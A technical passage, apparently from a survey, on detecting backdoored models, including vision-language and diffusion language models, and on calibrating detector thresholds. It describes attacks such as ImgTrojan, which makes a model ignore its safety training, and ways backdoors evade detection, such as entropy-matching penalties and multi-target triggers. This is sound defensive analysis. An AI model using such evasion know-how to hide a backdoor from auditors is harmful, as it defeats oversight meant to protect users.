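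Pooling can also hide the difference or create a misleading one. DistScan ignores candidates with a confidence below 0.0005. For Faster R-CNN models, raising this cut-off to 0.001 reduced average accuracy on the COCO image set from 95.4% to 67.6%. With no cut-off, accuracy was 50%, because Faster R-CNN starts with the same number of candidates in every class, so the pooled shares are always equal.

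### EntropyScan

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a per-input measurement of attention into a verdict on the model. Ge and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. These models divide the image into patches and represent each patch as a visual token. Ge and colleagues argue that training a backdoor into a model disturbs how it spreads its attention over these tokens, even on clean images.

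The auditor needs access to the suspect model's attention weights, 200 clean images and a reference model, which is the original developer's official release with the same architecture. The method has five steps:

1. For each image, take the attention that the last token of the text gives to each visual token in the first layer of the language model. Rescale these weights to add up to 1, and call them p₁ to pₖ.
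2. Compute the Tsallis entropy, H = 1 − (p₁² + … + pₖ²), and average it over the attention heads and the steps in which the model generates its answer.
3. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of H over the images on the reference model. Convert the entropies from both models into z-scores, z = (H − μ)/σ.
4. Score each image by |z − m|, where m is the median of the reference model's z-scores.
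5. Compute the AUC between the suspect model's scores and the reference model's. If it is at least 0.8, call the suspect model backdoored.

With four patches, equal attention gives an entropy of 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If one patch gets 0.7 of the attention and the others get 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.48. Suppose the reference model's entropies have a mean of 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a median z-score of 0.1. An image with an entropy of 0.84 on the suspect model then has a z-score of −3 and a score of 3.1.

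Because μ and σ come from the reference model, the z-scores keep any overall shift in the suspect model. Step 4 takes the absolute value, so the auditor doesn't have to know whether a backdoor makes attention more or less concentrated.

Small shifts in entropy do not reach an AUC cut-off of 0.8. If the scores were normal and every image's entropy moved by 0.2 standard deviations, the AUC would be about 0.506. Reaching 0.8 would take a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations on every image. The cut-off therefore leaves room for the changes in attention that ordinary fine-tuning may cause.

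Ge and colleagues tested the method on 96 backdoored and 96 benign models. They fine-tuned every model from LLaVA-1.5-7B or Otter-3B, training each benign model on clean data with the same settings as a backdoored one. The backdoors came from three attacks: ShadowCast, whose trigger is a nearly invisible change across the whole image; ImgTrojan, which uses particular images to make a model ignore its safety training; and VL-Trojan, which uses triggers in the image and the text to produce a fixed sentence about a banana.

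The precision was 1.000, so every model the method flagged was backdoored. The recall, or model-level TPR, was 0.973. Inspecting a model took about 4.4 seconds. The table breaks down the results and includes a baseline that Ge and colleagues adapted from activation clustering.

| Attack | Average AUC | EntropyScan recall | Activation clustering recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong labels | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.094 |
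| ShadowCast, persuasive text | 0.926 | 0.938 | 0.000 |
| ImgTrojan, hypothetical answers | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| ImgTrojan, AntiGPT prompt | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| VL-Trojan, each of four image encoders | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The AUCs in the table must be averages of the values from step 5, not measures of how well the method separates backdoored models from benign ones. In the first row, the method caught 87.5% of backdoored models without a false alarm, so its model-level AUC would have to be at least 0.875, but the table lists 0.852.

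This also explains why more images made little difference. For ShadowCast, the average AUC was 0.868 with 100 images, 0.889 with 200, 0.871 with 500 and 0.884 with 1,000. Additional images reduce the random error in each model's AUC, as the variance formula predicts, but they don't increase a weakly affected model's distance from the reference. If the images are treated as independent, the random error near the cut-off is only about 0.02 with 200 images, so an auditor gains little from scoring more.

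The missed models probably had weak backdoors. When Ge and colleagues poisoned 0.14% of the training data with ShadowCast, the attack success rate was 16% and the average AUC was 0.766, below the cut-off. At 0.57% these figures were 49% and 0.836, and at 4.28% they were 95% and 1.000.

An attacker could also train the model to keep its attention entropy close to normal. With the strongest penalty Ge and colleagues tried, the average AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, while the attack success rate fell from 81% to 70%. An average of 0.813 is barely above the cut-off, so the method may well have missed some of these models, and the backdoor still usually worked. Ge and colleagues nevertheless regard these results as evidence of resilience.

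The lack of false alarms among 96 benign models is consistent with a true model-level FPR of up to about 3%. That estimate applies to models like those tested, which were trained for two passes over fairly small datasets. A benign model fine-tuned for much longer, or on medical scans, might differ more from the official release. Ge and colleagues also compared layers and entropy formulas on their own collection of models, so a fresh collection would be a fairer test of the settings they recommend.

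### Three per-input methods adapted to judge models

Ge and colleagues describe how to convert activation clustering and two other defences into model-level detectors, using the same clean images and official reference model. They report results only for activation clustering.

The converted version of activation clustering runs the clean images through both models and averages the first-layer activations of each image's visual tokens. With 200 images, this gives 400 lists of numbers. The method reduces these lists to fewer dimensions, then splits them into two clusters using k-means, which receives no information about which model each list came from.

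The model score is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the clusters match the two models. It is 1 if each cluster contains the lists from one model and about 0 if the match is no better than chance. A high value means the models represent the images differently, which the method takes as a sign of a backdoor.

The k-means method had an average recall of 0.735, with no false alarms. It caught every VL-Trojan model but almost no ShadowCast models. K-means tends to split the lists along their largest differences. If the largest difference is between indoor and outdoor scenes, each cluster will contain about half of the lists from each model, and the index will be near 0 even if a backdoor has shifted all the suspect model's activations slightly. ShadowCast may have caused such a shift. EntropyScan summarises each image as one number and compares the models directly, so it doesn't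 depend on the backdoor being the largest source of variation.

The average precision and recall are more informative here than the F1 scores that Ge and colleagues report. F1 is normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0 when recall is 0. Their figures match the ordinary average, so activation clustering gets an F1 of 0.500 on the ShadowCast attack even though it caught nothing.

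The second defence, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), comes from *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025). It removes poisoned examples from a training set by looking for images on which attention is unusually concentrated and its entropy therefore low. For the model-level version, Ge and colleagues average the entropy in each layer over the clean images. They then look for layers in which a collection of models falls into two groups, using the index

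BSI = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' means and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. With means of 0.9 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03, the index is 2. The method averages the entropy over the layers with a high index and calls the models in the lower-entropy group backdoored.

An auditor with a single suspect model can't form two groups, and a collection of clean models might split for other reasons, such as different training data. It also isn't clear that a backdoor should lower the entropy of clean images, since they contain no trigger. Even among images with triggers, according to *TCAP* (2026), low entropy is typical of small patches that draw the model's attention to one place, while triggers spread over the whole image cause no significant drop.

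The third defence, SRD (Semantic Reward Defense), stops triggers from working by altering images while the model is in use. Its converted form compares the suspect model's and the reference model's answers on the same clean images. The similarity of two answers is the average of their Jaccard similarity (the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both) and the cosine similarity of their word counts. The model score is 1 minus the average similarity over the images.

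For example, "a dog on grass" and "a brown dog on grass" share four of five words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. Their cosine similarity is 0.89, so the average is about 0.85 and this image contributes 0.15 to the model score. The score rises whenever a model's wording changes, which often happens with benign fine-tuning. A backdoor that doesn't change ordinary answers might raise the score less than a harmless change in style.

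## Setting the threshold with clean data and clean models

To set a threshold, an auditor needs to know how high scores get without a backdoor. Clean validation inputs can show this for single inputs, and clean reference models can show it for whole models. Either way, the auditor ranks a new score among scores from known clean cases. The number of clean cases limits how low an error rate the auditor can guarantee.

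### Ranking an input among clean inputs

A simple threshold is a high quantile of the clean validation scores. With 200 clean inputs and a target FPR of 5%, the auditor can flag any input that scores above the tenth-highest of them. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods based on ranks, expresses the same rule as a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

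Here n is the number of clean validation inputs. The auditor flags x if p(x) is at most 0.05. If seven of the 200 clean inputs score at least as high as x, the p-value is 8/201, or 0.040, and the auditor flags x. If twelve do, the p-value is 13/201, or 0.065, and the auditor does not flag x.

The rule works for any score distribution, so it avoids the trouble STRIP had with its normal approximation. It does assume exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 200 validation inputs and a new clean input is equally likely. The new input is then equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so it lands in the top ten with probability 10/201, or 4.98%.

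Validation inputs that the auditor used to fit the score are not exchangeable with new ones. Kou and colleagues encountered an extreme case with their screenshot agent. They had fewer clean inputs than the layer's 2,048 activations, so every input used to estimate the covariance matrix got exactly the same Mahalanobis distance. They had to set the threshold on separate clean inputs.

The number of clean inputs also limits how strict the rule can be, because with n inputs the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A target of 1% therefore requires at least 99. When Kou and colleagues cut their calibration data to 100 steps, an earlier stage of the method used half of them, and the remaining 50 could guarantee a rate no lower than 1/51, or about 2%.

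Tied scores kept SCALE-UP from ever raising an alarm on the screenshot agent, and they can have the same effect on ordinary images. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) set thresholds for several detectors at the 90% quantile of clean scores, and SCALE-UP flagged nothing, although its average AUC was 0.840. Breaking ties at random would restore the intended 10% false-positive rate, but chance would then determine which of the tied inputs were flagged.

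### Error in the threshold itself

The 4.98% is an average over all the validation sets the auditor might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is a little too high or too low. If the scores are independent draws without ties, the true FPR of a threshold at the kth-highest of n scores follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1). For the tenth-highest of 200 scores, the true rate lies between 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of validation sets.

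Kou and colleagues saw this variation when they randomly split their data 20 times. With a target of 1%, the overall false-alarm rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% for each of five backdoored agents. In the worst split, 7 of 298 clean steps (2.3%) raised an alarm.

Yu bounds the error with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of a sample can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

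true FPR ≤ α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where α is the target. For 200 inputs and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.096, so a threshold meant to give 5% could really give about 14.6%. This is higher than the 8.4% from the beta distribution because the inequality covers every possible threshold at once. An auditor who fixes the rank in advance can use the beta distribution, while one who has tried several thresholds on the same clean inputs needs the wider margin.

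Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, build a margin into the threshold so that the true FPR stays below the target with high probability. By default they use 1,000 clean inputs. At a 5% target and 95% confidence, the margin is then 4.3 percentage points, which leaves only about seven clean scores above the threshold. A threshold based on the beta distribution could leave 38 above it with the same assurance, so the extra caution probably reduces detection considerably. With fewer than 738 clean inputs, the margin exceeds 5 percentage points, and their method uses the highest clean score as the threshold.

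In Yu's own tests, the thresholds controlled the FPR well. With a target of 10%, the measured FPR averaged 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and ranged from 6.6% to 9.8% on two sets of medical images and one of 3D shapes. But a detector can meet its FPR target and still fail to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. On one type of network, VGG16-BN, the detector flagged about 10% of clean inputs and 10.1% of triggered ones.

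Lin and colleagues' thresholds were much less accurate. Their score, RPP, measures how much random noise changes a model's predicted probabilities. They used 100 clean inputs to set a threshold on it, then looked for poisoned training examples. At a nominal FPR of 5%, the measured FPR ranged from 1.2% to 31.2% across four image sets with varying class imbalance. An unlucky choice of 100 inputs would rarely push the true rate above about 11%, so exchangeability must have failed in some of these tests. One possible reason is that the model had trained on the examples being inspected but not on the clean inputs used to set the threshold. Lin and colleagues also state their bound on the FPR, 5% plus 1/(n + 1), as if it held for every set of clean inputs, but the rank argument supports it only on average over such sets.

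An error in the threshold affects every input, so an auditor who counts flags can't average it out by scoring more inputs, just as with the clean model that has an 8% flag rate. If the auditor sets the per-input threshold at the tenth-highest of 200 clean scores, the rule of 68 flags in 1,000 inputs raises a false alarm about 14% of the time, instead of less than 1%. To get back to 1%, the auditor would have to require nearly 100 flags, more than the roughly 92 expected from the backdoored model. With 2,000 validation inputs, requiring about 72 flags is enough. An auditor with a limited supply of clean inputs should therefore use many of them to set the threshold.

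Setting a threshold for the maximum score takes even more clean inputs. With 200 scored inputs and a model-level FPR of 5%, only about one clean input in 3,900 may exceed the threshold, so the auditor needs about 3,900 clean inputs to estimate it. A rank argument gives nearly the same number. If 200 scored inputs and 3,800 validation inputs are exchangeable, the highest of the 4,000 scores comes from one of the 200 scored inputs with probability 5%. This 5% is again only an average over possible validation sets. To be 95% confident that the highest clean score is a strict enough threshold, the auditor would need about 11,700 clean inputs.

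### UNMASK's 50 prompts

Some methods use far fewer clean examples. UNMASK, from *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), sets its threshold with 50 clean prompts. It works on masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in many hidden tokens at once instead of one after another. UNMASK hides each token of a prompt in turn. A token scores high if hiding it greatly changes the predicted answer and the rest of the prompt doesn't make that token more likely. The prompt's score is its highest token score.

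For a 5% target, UNMASK uses the third-highest of the 50 clean scores as its threshold, since 5% of 50 is 2.5 and the method rounds up. The expected FPR is 3/51, or 5.9%, but the true rate for a particular set of 50 prompts could easily be from about 1% to 14%. The conformal rule would use the second-highest score, with an expected rate of 3.9%.

Wang and colleagues also checked the procedure on models without a backdoor, which few studies of per-input detectors do. They set the threshold on 50 prompts and tested it on 50 others. Across eight settings, the FPR ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% and averaged 6.3%, close to the rate expected from the ranks.

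A threshold set for one model can't be reused on another. Across 40 combinations of model and backdoor, thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a factor of about 75. Recomputing the threshold for each model solves this for a filter, but it also gives clean and backdoored models about the same number of flags on clean prompts. UNMASK nevertheless describes a flagged prompt as grounds for calling the model backdoored. If an auditor sets the threshold on 50 clean prompts and runs 50 more through a clean model, the chance of at least one flag is 88%.

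Because the score is a maximum over tokens, longer prompts might raise more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting 500 clean prompts in half 30 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring the FPR on the other. The FPR was 4.6% overall, 2.4% for prompts of up to 50 tokens, and between 3.9% and 7.0% for longer ones, with no steady rise as length increased. A threshold that gives the intended FPR on average can therefore give a different FPR for a particular kind of input. An auditor who is scoring mostly that kind should choose similar inputs for validation.

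### Ranking a model among clean models

The same argument applies to model scores. If an auditor sets the cut-off at the highest score among n clean reference models, and a clean suspect model is exchangeable with them, the suspect has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. The expected model-level FPR is therefore 20% with four clean models, the number in Lelle's comparison of adapters. The highest FPR consistent with the data at 95% confidence is much larger:

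| Clean models | Expected FPR | Highest FPR consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 96 | 1.0% | 3% |

The last column also applies when the auditor fixed the threshold beforehand and it then flagged none of n clean models, as with EntropyScan's 96 benign models. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm. Scoring more inputs on each model doesn't change any of these figures.

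An auditor with few clean models can get a lower nominal false-positive rate by assuming that model scores follow a normal distribution. With 14 clean models, a cut-off 2.74 standard deviations above their mean should flag 1% of clean models. With four, the cut-off has to be 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, because the estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain. But 14 models are too few to check whether the assumption holds far out in the tail, where the cut-off lies.

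Exchangeability is also harder to arrange for models than for inputs, because the auditor often has too little data to train reference models properly.

### CBD

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tried to make do with poorly trained reference models. They assume that the auditor has a small clean validation set but no accurate clean model for the task. They argue that an auditor with such a model could use it in place of the suspect model and wouldn't need a verdict. That is true of a buyer but not of a regulator. The auditor therefore trains "shadow" models with the suspect's architecture on the small validation set. Xian and colleagues' per-input method, also abbreviated CBD, is a different method.

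The score comes from what the model does with noisy images:

1. For each of the K classes, pick a random image that the model puts in that class.
2. Add random noise to the image 1,024 times and record the share of noisy copies that the model puts in each class. This gives a list of K probabilities for each image.
3. Average the K lists.
4. Take the largest entry of the average as the model score, which the paper calls the local dominant probability.

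Suppose there are four classes and a clean model keeps 91% of each image's noisy copies in the original class and spreads the rest evenly across the other three. Every entry of the average is 0.25, the lowest possible score. Now suppose a backdoor makes the model put 40% of the noisy copies of each image from the first three classes into class 4 and keep the other 60% in the original class. All the copies of the class-4 image stay in class 4. The entry for class 4 is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55, which is the model score.

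The images carry no trigger, so a backdoor can affect them only if it changes the model's behaviour nearby. Xiang and colleagues prove that some backdoors must. Suppose the model puts at least 95% of the noisy copies of every triggered image in the target class, and the trigger is small enough to move an image by no more than one standard deviation of the noise. Then at least 74% of the noisy copies of each clean image must also land in the target class, and the model score is at least 0.74. If the threshold is lower than that, the method is certain to detect the backdoor, apart from error in estimating the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. In general, if π is the lowest share for the triggered images, Δ the largest distance by which the trigger moves an image, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the score is at least

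1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − π) + Δ/σ)

Detection is therefore easiest to guarantee for small triggers that survive noise. The guarantee is weaker for large patches. On traffic signs, it covered only 5% of the models with a BadNets patch, though the method detected 75% of them.

Real clean models are less regular than the four-class example. Xiang and colleagues increase the noise until the shadow models put less than 10% of noisy copies in the original class, and at that point a model may favour one class even without a backdoor. In a test on photographs of house numbers, with ten classes, 20 clean models had an average score of 0.445, far above the minimum of 0.1, so the auditor can't set a sensible threshold without scoring other models.

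### CBD's p-value and its bound

To compare the suspect with N shadow models, CBD computes

q = 1 − (1 + number of shadow scores below the suspect's) / (N + 1)

and calls the suspect backdoored if q is at most α. If B shadow scores are below the suspect's, q equals (N − B)/(N + 1). The standard conformal p-value is (1 + N − B)/(N + 1), because it counts the suspect itself, so the printed formula is too low by 1/(N + 1).

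With 19 shadow models and α = 0.05, the standard p-value flags the suspect only if it scores above all 19, which has a 5% chance of happening for an exchangeable clean model. CBD's formula also flags the suspect if exactly one shadow model scores higher, since q is then 1/20, so its expected FPR is 10%. With ten shadow models, the standard p-value is at least 1/11, or 9.1%, so it cannot flag a suspect at the 5% level. CBD's formula gives q = 0 and flags the suspect if it scores highest, and the auditor might not realise that this happens to one clean model in eleven.

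The paper's theorem does account for this. A particular set of shadow models may give a threshold that is too high or too low, so the bound on the FPR is a beta distribution, as for input thresholds. For 19 shadow models at a nominal 5%, the distribution is Beta(2, 18), with a mean of 10%. With 100 shadow models the mean is 5.9%, so the gap from the nominal rate matters mainly when there are few shadow models.

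The bound doesn't require clean suspects to be exchangeable with the shadow models, only that they tend to score no higher. Xiang and colleagues expect this because the shadow models have less training data and so respond more erratically to noise. The FPR may then be well below the bound, but backdoored models also have to beat an inflated threshold. To make up for this, CBD can treat the m highest shadow scores as outliers. The formula for q becomes

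q = 1 − (1 + the smaller of B and N − m) / (N − m + 1)

and the bound becomes Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down. The table shows the effect with 100 shadow models and α = 0.05. Each TPR is an average over three kinds of trigger.

| Shadow scores treated as outliers | Mean of the FPR bound | TPR / FPR, traffic signs | TPR / FPR, house numbers | TPR / FPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
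| 0 | 5.9% | 83% / 0% | 85% / 0% | 65% / 0% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 77% / 20% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 93% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 78% / 25% |

On the first two image sets, the adjusted threshold detected more backdoors and produced no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the adjustment reduced Youden's J from 0.65 to 0.53, and the FPR rose about as far as the bound allows. An auditor with only clean models can't tell which result to expect, so a nominal 5% FPR with 20 outliers is better read as "up to about 25%, or more with an unlucky set of shadow models".

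The threshold also depends on how much data the shadow models get. With 20 scores treated as outliers and shadow models trained on 5,000 images, CBD detected 75% of CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets patch and flagged 25% of clean models. With 1,000 images, the suspect models' scores were the same, but the shadow models scored higher, which raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 35% and 0%.

Unbalanced training data, which caused errors in SCALE-UP, seems to affect this score less. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 more clean models on house numbers, with about two and a half times as many images in one class as in each of the others. These models scored 0.429 on average, compared with 0.445 for the balanced models. The imbalance was mild, however, compared with the 200-to-1 ratio in Lin and colleagues' tests.

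### Comparing one class with the rest

Some methods avoid reference models by comparing the suspect model's classes with one another. For each class, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) searches for an input that maximises the class's margin, the amount by which its logit exceeds the highest logit of any other class. It runs the search from several random patterns and keeps the largest margin. Training with a trigger should give the target class an unusually large maximum margin, whatever the trigger looks like, so the method tests whether any class is an outlier. It needs no clean inputs.

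An outlier test needs an estimate of how much margins vary between classes in a clean model. Ranking the classes doesn't help, because one class always has the highest margin. The auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution and fit it to perhaps nine numbers if there are ten classes.

*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi et al., 2025), an entry in the 2025 Rayan AI Contest, builds on MM-BD but starts from clean images. It runs these through the first part of the network, then adjusts the resulting activations for 100 steps to make the model as confident as possible in a given class. It then leaves out the class with the highest score, fits an exponential distribution to the other classes' scores and computes the chance that this distribution would produce a score at least as high as the one left out. If the chance is below 0.08, it classifies the model as backdoored. The entry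 classified 78% of the contest's models correctly and came second in its category, while MM-BD classified about 60% correctly.

The 0.08 is the false positive rate for a single score, but the test always uses the highest score, so the model-level FPR is higher. If ten scores come from the same known distribution, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.08 is 57%. Leaving the highest score out of the fit raises the FPR further, because the fitted average is then too low. If the scores of clean ten-class models followed an exponential distribution starting at zero, the rule would flag about 84% of them.

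The method did much better than that in the contest, so the clean models' scores must have been more evenly matched than an exponential distribution implies. Nafisi and colleagues say they tried all the candidate distributions in a standard software library and kept the one that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. The test runs without reference models, but its designers needed labelled models, and another auditor's models might require a different distribution or cut-off.

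Classes can also differ for reasons other than a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues compared CBD with Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for an unusually small one. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 20% of clean models trained on traffic signs, 40% on house numbers and 20% on CIFAR-10.

All these tests assume that the attacker targets one class, or at most a few, and they can fail otherwise, as SODA did when all ten classes had backdoors. CBD has the same weakness despite its shadow models, and Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several targets from their claims. In the four-class example, suppose the backdoor sends 40% of each image's noisy copies to the next class, with copies of class 4 images going to class 1. Each class loses 40% of its own copies and gains as many from another class, so every entry of the average is 0.25 and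 the model gets the same score as a clean one.

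## Setting the threshold with labelled models: the SCALE-UP test

An auditor who has backdoored reference models as well as clean ones can set the threshold that best separates the two groups. Berta and colleagues did this in the mystery-shopping study for their own method and for SCALE-UP, the filter that counts how many brightened copies of an image keep its label. This is one of the few tests of an input filter as a detector of backdoored models, and SCALE-UP did badly. It would probably do worse on new models than the published figures suggest, because the researchers chose its threshold using the same models they tested it on.

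### Youden's J

For a threshold t, Youden's J is

J(t) = TPR(t) − FPR(t)

where both rates are shares of models. A threshold that flags every model has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flags none has a J of 0 − 0 = 0. Perfect separation gives 1. A negative J means that the threshold flags a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones.

If the two groups are the same size, the share of models classified correctly is (J + 1)/2. With 14 clean and 14 backdoored models, each mistake lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07. A J of 0.86 therefore means two mistakes in 28, and a J of 0.43 means eight.

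*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) also describes J in terms of pairs. If an auditor draws one clean and one backdoored model at random, J is the chance that the threshold flags only the backdoored one, minus the chance that it flags only the clean one. Unlike accuracy, J doesn't depend on how many models of each kind the auditor has. In a pool of 100 clean and four backdoored models, a detector that never flags anything has 96% accuracy but a J of 0.

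To find the threshold with the highest J, the auditor sorts the model scores and tries one threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores. This is enough because TPR and FPR change only when the threshold passes a model's score.

### A worked example with eight models

Suppose four clean models score 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.45, and four backdoored models score 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. These are the thresholds worth considering:

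| Threshold between | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 and 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 and 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Two intervals tie for the highest J, and every threshold inside them does equally well on these eight models. Berta and colleagues use the midpoint of the best interval and break ties by choosing the greatest midpoint, which here gives 0.465 instead of 0.38. This rule selects the stricter threshold, which means accepting a missed backdoor to avoid a false alarm.

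Such details matter when there are few models. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), in *cutpointr*, note that some statistical packages return midpoints and others don't. If a package flagged only scores of at least 0.48, a suspect model scoring 0.47 would pass, but the midpoint rule would flag it.

The J of 0.75 is probably too high for new models, because the auditor chose the threshold after seeing these scores. Thiele and Hirschfeld warn that thresholds chosen this way vary a lot from sample to sample and look better than they are. Leave-one-out testing deals with the overestimate. The auditor removes one model, chooses the threshold on the other seven, and uses it to judge the model left out. After doing this for all eight models, the auditor computes J from the eight verdicts.

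When the auditor leaves out the clean model that scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.38 perfectly separates the other seven. The left-out model scores above that threshold, so it is wrongly flagged as backdoored. When the auditor leaves out the backdoored model that scores 0.40, the threshold is 0.465, so that model is wrongly judged clean. The other six verdicts are correct, so the leave-one-out TPR is 0.75, the FPR is 0.25 and J is 0.50.

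Leave-one-out can itself be biased. Removing a clean model leaves the backdoored ones in a slight majority, and removing a backdoored model does the reverse. Austin, Pe'er and Korem showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) that this can push a classifier towards the wrong answer. On random data, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23, when it should have been 0.5. They correct for this by also removing a random case from the other group.

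A threshold chosen using J should be much less vulnerable, since J divides each group's count by that group's size. If the scores are useless and don't change when the auditor removes a model, leave-one-out J averages zero.

### When the two errors have different costs

Suppose a share P of the models that an auditor will examine have backdoors. A missed backdoor costs c_miss, and a false alarm costs c_alarm. The expected cost per model is then

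P × c_miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − P) × c_alarm × FPR

The threshold with the highest J also has the lowest expected cost if P × c_miss equals (1 − P) × c_alarm. Smits (2010) therefore argues in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that anyone who maximises J implicitly chooses a ratio of costs. Under that ratio, a missed backdoor counts as much as one false alarm if half the models have backdoors, three if a quarter do, and 99 if 1% do.

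An auditor may not agree with that ratio. If 1% of models have backdoors and a missed backdoor is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the auditor should maximise TPR − 9.9 × FPR. With 14 clean reference models, one false alarm lowers this value by 0.71, about as much as missing ten of 14 backdoored models, so the best threshold will usually be above all the clean scores.

Weighting the two kinds of error by how bad they are can also break the tie in the eight-model example. With a weight of 9.9 on the FPR, the threshold of 0.465 is clearly better. If a missed backdoor were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the weight would be 0.099 and the threshold of 0.38 would be better, with a total of 0.98 compared with 0.75 at 0.465.

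If the harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate, the auditor can limit the FPR and choose the threshold with the highest TPR within that limit. Thiele and Hirschfeld's software supports both this method and weighting errors by their harm. With 14 clean models, however, a 5% limit means that none may exceed the threshold, since one false alarm would make the FPR 7%. Berta and colleagues used J throughout, but say that an authority could replace it with a criterion that fits its own preferences.

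### The mystery-shopping models

The authority knows the training recipe but can't check the delivered model by training its own copy and comparing the weights. Parallel computation and rounding errors make exact reproduction difficult, so two runs that follow the recipe produce different models. A provider could hide a backdoor among these differences.

The authority therefore trains several clean models to measure how much clean models vary. Each uses a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

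For each backdoored reference model, Berta and colleagues picked the attacked class at random. The unrelated images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models, and from one further ImageNet class for the Imagenette models, which classify photographs into ten ImageNet classes. They left out the content that a clean model was already most likely to put in the attacked class, because it would have been close to a natural backdoor.

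For each of the two image sets, the researchers built three pools of models, each with 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. They used standard training for one pool and adversarial training on slightly altered images for the other two. The largest pixel change was 4/255 of the pixel range in one adversarial pool and 8/255 in the other.

### Model distance and converted SCALE-UP

Their own method compares the suspect model's logits with those of clean reference models. For an input x and two models with logits z₁ and z₂, the distance is

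d(x) = 1 − cos(z₁, z₂)

Suppose a reference model outputs logits of (5, 0, 1) for three classes. If the suspect outputs (5, 1, 0), the cosine is 25/26 and the distance is 0.04. If the suspect outputs (1, 5, 0), the cosine is 5/26 and the distance is 0.81.

The method computes this distance for every image in the scored set and takes the standard deviation, which gives one number for each pair of models. The suspect's model score is the median of these numbers over all the clean reference models. For example, if the numbers for five reference models are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.30, the model score is 0.13, and the unusually high 0.30 hardly affects it. When the suspect is one of the clean models in the pool, the method leaves out its comparison with itself.

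Berta and colleagues chose this version after testing five distances and four aggregation rules (mean, median, standard deviation and maximum) on five scored sets: training images, test images, perturbed test images, images generated by inversion and random pixels. They estimated J by leave-one-out, so they set each model's threshold using the other 27.

SCALE-UP has no built-in way of judging a model, so they converted it in four steps:

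1. Compute the SCALE-UP score of every image in a scored set, using the generated, test or training images.
2. Combine the scores with the mean, median, standard deviation or maximum.
3. Find the threshold that maximises J over all 28 models in the pool.
4. Report that J for whichever of the four rules did best.

Steps 3 and 4 give SCALE-UP an advantage over the distance method because both the threshold and the rule suit the models the researchers judged.

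### The results

The table gives J for both methods and for SODA, a detector designed for semantic backdoors. The fractions are the largest pixel changes in adversarial training.

| Method and scored set | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4/255 | Imagenette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distance, generated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
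| Model distance, test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Model distance, training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SCALE-UP, generated | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SCALE-UP, test | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| SCALE-UP, training | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

SCALE-UP's best result was 0.50, or 21 correct verdicts out of 28. The distance method's worst result in the table was 0.64, even though its test was harder.

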